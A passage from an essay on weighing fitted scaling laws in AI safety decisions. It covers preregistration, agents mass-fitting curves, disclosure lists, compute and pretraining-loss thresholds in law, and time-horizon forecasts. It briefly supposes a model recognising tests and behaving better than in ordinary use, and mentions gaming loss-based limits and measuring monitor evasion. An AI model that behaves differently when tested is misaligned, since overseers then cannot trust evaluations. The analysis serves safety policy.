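Registering a plan doesn't have to delay an experiment, because a dated public record doesn't need anyone's approval. Some researchers will object that AI changes too quickly for registration, but that concern applies when registration means waiting months for approval, since a law about current models could be out of date before the experiment starts. Canale's whole project, including development, cost about $360 in computing. The pilot's main runs took 68 hours of GPU time, and a separately registered replication on Qwen3 models, which reused the same code, took 2.5 hours. Researchers do have to settle their analysis early, but they would have to make most of those decisions anyway. A company that wants to keep its plan secret could publish a digital fingerprint of it and release the document later.

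Preregistration still allows the exploration that discovery depends on, even though nobody can register a test for a pattern they haven't noticed yet. Canale tried out his design on separate development data and dropped a fifth risk, jailbreaks, before registering the study. Afterwards he ran three extra checks and labelled them as unregistered, so readers can tell them apart from the registered tests. One of them, the change of target, moved his result on false answers from "scaling helps" to "undetermined". Exploration therefore produced one of the most serious criticisms of a registered result.

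The strongest objection is that a registered fit can still use the wrong formula. Canale registered a plain power law and a test of whether the line bends. The test suggested that the effort needed to correct false answers and risky dispositions grows more steeply in larger models, although only the result for dispositions remained significant after he corrected for the number of tests. In a later, unregistered fit, the slope for dispositions at 72 billion parameters was 0.99, about twice the registered exponent of 0.48. Scaling therefore helps over the range as a whole, but may not help at the top of it.

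Researchers can reduce this risk by also registering the rival formulas, the rule for choosing between them, and a forecast for a model they have not yet tested. Registration would not reveal a flaw in the training set-up that nobody has thought of. It prevents researchers from choosing an analysis because of its result, and it should get credit only for that.

If the researchers have already seen the data, they can run every reasonable analysis and publish the full range of results, much as METR did for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. For the invented laboratory, this would mean a table with 36 rows.

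### When AI agents do the fitting

Most human researchers will run out of time after a few dozen fits, but an AI agent can easily run thousands. Suppose an agent measures 200 unrelated behaviours in six models, and none of the behaviours depends on model size. If the noise is random, an average of about three of the 200 will still give a straight-line fit against size with an R² above 0.8, and the chance of finding at least one is 96 per cent.

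Agents may be especially prone to this. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts their ability at tasks whose results a computer can check with their lack of creativity and judgement in open-ended research. A computer can check whether R² has improved, but deciding whether the resulting curve means anything takes judgement.

METR (2026) notes that reports of AI contributions to AI research are also biased towards successes, which makes them hard to generalise from.

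Automation also makes full disclosure easier. Software can log every fit an agent runs, including abandoned ones that a person might forget, and the researchers can publish the log. They also need to report how many times they ran the agent, since otherwise they could run it twenty times and publish only the most impressive log. As a further safeguard, they can withhold the largest model's results from the agent until it has submitted a forecast.

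### A minimum disclosure list

A researcher could attach the one-page list below to any fitted law. The right-hand column gives the error each item would help a reader find.

| Disclose | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| The models and sizes the law is meant to cover, and where it may fail | Treating a pattern in one model family as a general rule |
| The number of sizes, training runs, seeds and families, as well as requests and checkpoints | Counting many measurements of a few models as a large sample |
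| How the researchers counted parameters and computing power, and which training settings changed with size | A slope caused by the counting method or the recipe |
| Every metric and scoring rule examined, including those that showed no trend | Switching metrics, and jumps created by scoring |
| Every model or run left out, with the reason and the result when it is put back | A slope that depends on convenient exclusions |
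| Runs that never reached the target, rates of zero, and how the fit handled them | Slopes distorted by missing or altered points |
| Every formula tried, the rule for choosing one, and the forecast from each close rival | A confident forecast that depends on the choice of curve |
| For a threshold, the range searched and the fit of a smooth curve | A break that the search itself produced |
| The measure of misfit, optimiser, starting values and stopping rule | A fit that stopped before reaching the best constants |
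| An interval for each constant, and what the researchers resampled to get it | False precision |
| The error on unseen data, the error of a naive rule on the same data, and the date of the forecast | A good fit to old data presented as successful prediction |
| The measurements, the code and the unrounded constants | Arithmetic and rounding errors that nobody else can check |
| The registered plan, its date and every deviation | Choices made after seeing the results |
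| For automated work, a log of every fit and the number of agent runs | A lucky result picked from thousands |

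## Deciding how much weight a law gets in a safety decision

How good a law has to be depends on what happens if it is wrong. A rough law may be good enough when an error would do little harm, but when the harm could be serious, even a law that meets every item on the disclosure list may be too weak.

### Matching the evidence to the use

Choosing the next experiment requires the least confidence in a fitted law. If the hypothetical laboratory has tested three model sizes and wants to pick a fourth, a rough power law is good enough, because a bad choice wastes one training run and the laboratory will see the error in the results. The laboratory doesn't need to know which formula is right. It can train the size within its budget at which the formulas' predictions differ most.

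A trigger for closer testing needs better evidence. Suppose a developer runs an extra month of tests on any model with a predicted failure rate above 1 per cent. A false alarm wastes a month, but a missed alarm could let a dangerous model through with only routine checks. The law should therefore have correctly predicted the failure rate of at least one model larger than those used to fit it, and the developer should use the pessimistic end of its predicted range. The developer also has to be able to measure the quantity that triggers the tests before release, and shouldn't be able to manipulate it easily.

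A law needs the strongest support when it is used to declare a system safe, because it is then used in place of evidence about the system itself. It would need some evidence of a mechanism and a record of correct forecasts, made in advance, for several model families and over jumps as large as the one in question. Even its pessimistic forecast would have to meet the safety limit. None of the safety laws reviewed earlier has such a forecasting record.

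In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise to new situations. He wants developers to build safety cases, structured arguments that a particular system is safe. A fitted law can contribute to a safety case, for example by showing that a model's test results are in line with those of smaller models, but most of the evidence has to come from tests of the system itself.

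### Laws that reassure and laws that warn

False reassurance is harder to detect than a false warning, because a warning tends to prompt tests that reveal the error. If a law predicts a failure rate of 5 per cent and the true rate is 1 per cent, the developer tests the model, finds the lower rate, and has lost only the time and money spent on testing. If the law predicts 0.5 per cent and the true rate is 5 per cent, the developer may skip those tests and learn about the error from an accident.

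A simple rule takes the two costs into account. Let p be the chance that a model exceeds the safety limit, K the cost of an unnecessary delay, and L the loss from releasing a model that exceeds the limit. Waiting is better on average if

p > K/(K + L)

If L is 39 times K, the developer should wait whenever p is above 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the computing power that AI companies spend on making models more capable. They say they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let real capabilities work escape the limit. But they wouldn't count all work, partly because that would stop companies from using their remaining computing power for safety research.

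False alarms can do harm in other ways too. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. A limit set far too low could delay those defences, and a developer who has had several false alarms may ignore the next one.

### Where a failure rate crosses its limit

Suppose the invented laboratory finds a kind of failure that becomes more common with scale. A model trained with 10^24 operations deletes files it should have kept in 0.1 per cent of tasks, and the rate grows as training compute to the power b. The laboratory's limit is 1 per cent, ten times the current rate. If C is the compute at which the rate reaches the limit, then

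(C/10^24)^b = 10, so log C = 24 + 1/b

with the logarithm in base 10. The rate reaches the limit after 1/b decades of additional compute.

The laboratory estimates b as 0.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.2 to 0.6. The table shows three limits the laboratory could set and the failure rate at each for different true values of b. The interval serves here as a rough statement of probability.

| Exponent used | Compute limit | Rate if b = 0.2 | Rate if b = 0.4 | Rate if b = 0.6 | Chance of exceeding 1% |
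|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10^25.7 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 10^26.5 | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 10^29 | 1% | 10% | 100% | 97.5% |

The highest limit is about 2,000 times the lowest, although all three come from the same fit. The central estimate is right only for a laboratory that considers an unnecessary delay as bad as exceeding the safety limit. A laboratory that considers exceeding the limit 39 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should stop at 10^25.7, while continuing to 10^29 amounts to treating the delay as 39 times worse than exceeding the limit.

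The interval for the crossing point is also lopsided, because the crossing point depends on 1/b. Raising b from 0.4 to 0.6 brings it forward by 0.8 orders of magnitude, while lowering b to 0.2 postpones it by 2.5. Someone who quotes "10^26.5, give or take" will probably imagine a symmetrical range and miss how close the dangerous end is.

The starting rate is also uncertain. If the 0.1 per cent came from 2 failures in 2,000 independent tasks, the true rate could be as high as 0.36 per cent. With b = 0.4, the rate would then reach 1 per cent at about 10^25.1 operations, well below even the cautious limit in the table. Testing the existing model on more tasks would be an easy way to reduce this uncertainty.

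### Compute thresholds in law

Governments already use training-compute thresholds to regulate AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses the same threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.

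Compute is attractive as a trigger because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and a high threshold exempts nearly all small developers. The reasoning behind it is that more compute lowers loss, lower loss makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. The evidence for the first step is good as long as the training recipe stays the same, but it is much weaker for the other two.

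In the best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion, and she credited better data and training methods for much of the progress of small models. Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses to produce its answers, which can greatly change what it can do.

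Hooker also found that none of the policies justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number, and that they left loopholes in how developers should count operations. When she wrote, no deployed model met the US threshold. She concluded that the thresholds rested on a belief that future levels of compute would bring new risks, even though models far below either threshold already produced more toxic text and memorised more private data as they grew.

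*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raised the related concern that laws in the US, the EU, the UK and China largely assumed that more pretraining was the way to more advanced AI, while companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering.

Hooker's main objection has held up well. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, also gives his view that a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss highly capable models. He said relying on it had already left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside the rules.

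The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and worries about plans to publish new algorithms. These plans assume that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster big enough to use the algorithms, but more clusters would be big enough if frontier models need less compute than expected. A reply on the same page points out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more than 10^26.

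Anthropic called SB 53's compute threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported the bill, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, so the proposal is not an obvious attempt to burden competitors. But a lower fixed threshold will also go out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a tenfold reduction would offset only about two years of progress.

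Hooker proposed setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, along with an index that combines several measures of risk. A percentile would keep up with progress, but it would flag the same share of models whether all of them were harmless or all were dangerous. Developers also couldn't be sure before training whether their model would exceed it. A fixed threshold that lawmakers review every year is easier to plan around, but the regulator should also be able to examine models below it. Either way, staying under the threshold should never count as evidence that a model is safe.

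### Limits on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss has an advantage over compute as the basis for a limit, because it reflects better training methods as well as more computing power. Pachocki proposed such limits on 22 November 2026, and Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the key passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. His example of a milestone to reach before crossing a limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

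A limit of this kind doesn't depend on a forecast of when models will reach it. OpenAI's model with a loss of 0.76 was 0.06 above the upper end of the window. Loss would fall by that much in under five months at the steep slope METR fitted to the 2026 models, but would take nearly three years at the earlier slope. A limit of 0.70 would stop the same model either way. But the limit does require evidence that new dangers appear near 0.70. That evidence comes mainly from one company's past models, and thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

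Kaplan objected in his 4 December reply that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, that developers could game the metric with almost no downside, and that a limit could push them towards more reinforcement learning. On the risks of that shift, 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan showed the missing gains with Anthropic's internal capability scores, which outsiders can't recalculate, but a separate analysis of public models supports the finding and estimates the size of the effect. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights to fit a formula that predicts capability from the base model's log-perplexity and the release date. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, models with the same log-perplexity improved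 by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). If the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on loss would remove only about half of the progress.

Ivanov calls that transfer far from certain. The estimate is itself a law fitted to 18 months of releases, and fitting it only to a single company's models could change it considerably. It also describes a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would probably put more effort into everything else, so progress could slow by less than half.

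Loss per token also can't be compared directly between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. GPT-4's loss is 0.91. If another company's tokeniser produced 30 per cent more tokens from the same text, a model that predicted the text exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.70. A rule that didn't adjust for this would stop a model no better than GPT-4. People at OpenAI replied that the adjustment is not hard, which is true of this problem, since measuring loss per character would fix it.

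Deliberate manipulation would be harder to deal with. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its log-perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, and a capability cap defined by loss would never apply to it. An auditor would spot this at once but might miss a subtler version. In some cases, such as a switch to predicting several tokens at a time, it may not even be clear what counts as cheating.

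Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, meaning progress that accumulates unused while a limit is in force. Researchers would keep finding better training methods, so a company that later broke the limit, or a rival that stole the methods, could advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, preferably with a reasonable third party judging compliance, because it would buy time and others could improve the standard later. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

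Kaplan would track three other quantities alongside loss: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A rule could require closer testing when any of the four crosses its limit. Suppose each measure flags 70 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. If their errors were independent, the rule would flag over 99 per cent of dangerous models and 34 per cent of harmless ones. Flagging that many harmless models may be acceptable if a flag means a month of testing, but probably not if it means a ban. In practice the errors would overlap, so the gain from combining the measures would be smaller.

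### Dates from the time horizon

Companies and governments also use forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and many extrapolate METR's time horizon trend. These forecasts can be very sensitive to a single constant. In one such model, changing a growth parameter from 0.92 to 1 moved the forecast date from 2034 to after 2045, and the data only weakly constrained that parameter.

A parameter of this kind sets how long each doubling of the horizon takes relative to the one before. At 1, every doubling takes equally long. At 0.92, each takes 8 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

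T·(1 − 0.92^n)/(1 − 0.92)

months instead of n·T. Going from the 27 hours that METR measured in November 2026 to a horizon of 125 years of work takes about 13.2 doublings. With a starting doubling time of 3.6 months, that is 47 months if the parameter is 1 and 30 months if it is 0.92. The gap grows if the first doublings are slower, or if the growth of computing power slows later on, because the longer path then runs into the slow years.

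New measurements will take a while to show which value is right. The two versions would reach a horizon of 216 hours, three doublings from now, less than a month apart. Their predicted horizons would differ by a factor of two, roughly the uncertainty in a single horizon, only after about a year and a half, when the faster version would have reached around 1,700 hours. To measure a horizon that long, METR would need tasks that take people most of a year.

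The forecast can still be useful for planning. A government that needs five years to train inspectors has a good reason to start now if 2034 is plausible, even if 2045 is too. Using the later date as a reason to wait would be a serious mistake, because the decision would then depend entirely on a parameter nobody can yet measure.

### Whether to lean on crude fits

People who favour using crude fits argue that the decisions can't wait. A company has to choose whether to start its next training run before anyone can collect ten more data points. Without a law, it will probably rely on someone's judgement, which is also an extrapolation from past experience, but one whose steps aren't written down. A fitted law at least gives a prediction that others can check.

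Simple trends have also predicted progress better than some confident sceptics did. In early 2025 many commentators thought pretraining was hitting a wall. Caputo cited growing evidence for this, and OpenAI's losses were nearly flat at the time, but a year later they were falling faster than before. A plain exponential also predicted METR's later horizons better than the S-curve that put the bend in June 2025. However, in both cases progress was faster than the old trend had implied, so the trends were inaccurate too.

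Critics reply that a formula looks more precise than it is. "10^26.5" looks like a measurement, even if the interval behind it covers more than three orders of magnitude. People can also keep using a number after its caveats have been forgotten. The 2023 executive order included the 10^26 threshold without a published justification. The order is no longer in force, but California adopted the number, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that many capable models now fall below it.

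Supporters and critics can both accept that the fits are uncertain and that unaided judgement is unreliable. They differ mainly over what people will do with a number. Supporters expect institutions to revise a rough number as evidence comes in, while critics expect them to treat it as settled, or to feel that having it means they have dealt with the problem.

The argument over loss limits depends on the same question. Larsen and colleagues accept a flawed limit because they expect others to improve it, and they think the risk that it crowds out better measures is probably smaller than the benefit of having a standard at all. In the comments on the post, Davidmanheim says regulation should start with a full stop to all training until developers have agreed on rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, would restrict the computing power that companies use for AI research instead of the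 capability of their models. All of them think a limit on pretraining loss alone is inadequate.

To find out how often institutions revise their numbers, researchers could list past technical limits in law and record how long each one stayed in force after the evidence for it changed. Until someone does this, the safest course is for the rule itself to require revision.

### Rules for using a law

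Decision-makers should use the range of forecasts instead of the central line. The range should cover every formula that fits the data about equally well and the uncertainty in each formula's constants. If the decision is the same across the whole range, more fitting is unnecessary. If it changes within the range, they should choose according to how harmful each error would be and write down the ratio of harms they assumed, so that others can object to it.

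They should also name in advance an observation that would void the law, because no result could count against it if they responded to each one by refitting the curve. The invented laboratory could train a model with 10^25 operations and test it on 20,000 unrelated tasks. Its law predicts about 32 failures if b is 0.2, 50 if b is 0.4 and 80 if b is 0.6. Allowing for chance, the laboratory could declare the law void if it sees fewer than about 20 failures or more than about 100. It should then limit training to sizes it has tested directly until a new law has passed its own test.

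Every law used in a decision needs an expiry date. METR has revised its doubling time about every ten months, so even a one-year expiry would have left the original seven-month figure in use for two months after its replacement. A law should also expire when the developer changes its training recipe. Any permission that relied on an expired law should lapse, but a limit based on one should stay in place until someone has reviewed it, because otherwise a developer could escape the limit by delaying the review.

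Finally, developers should test the system directly wherever they safely can, and compare the result with the law's forecast. Suppose the laboratory's law predicts a failure rate between 0.3 and 3 per cent for a new model, but the measured rate is 0.02 per cent. The new training recipe may have worked unusually well, or the model may have recognised the tests and behaved better than it will in ordinary use. The laboratory should find out which before it releases the model. Without the forecast, it might not have noticed that the result was odd.
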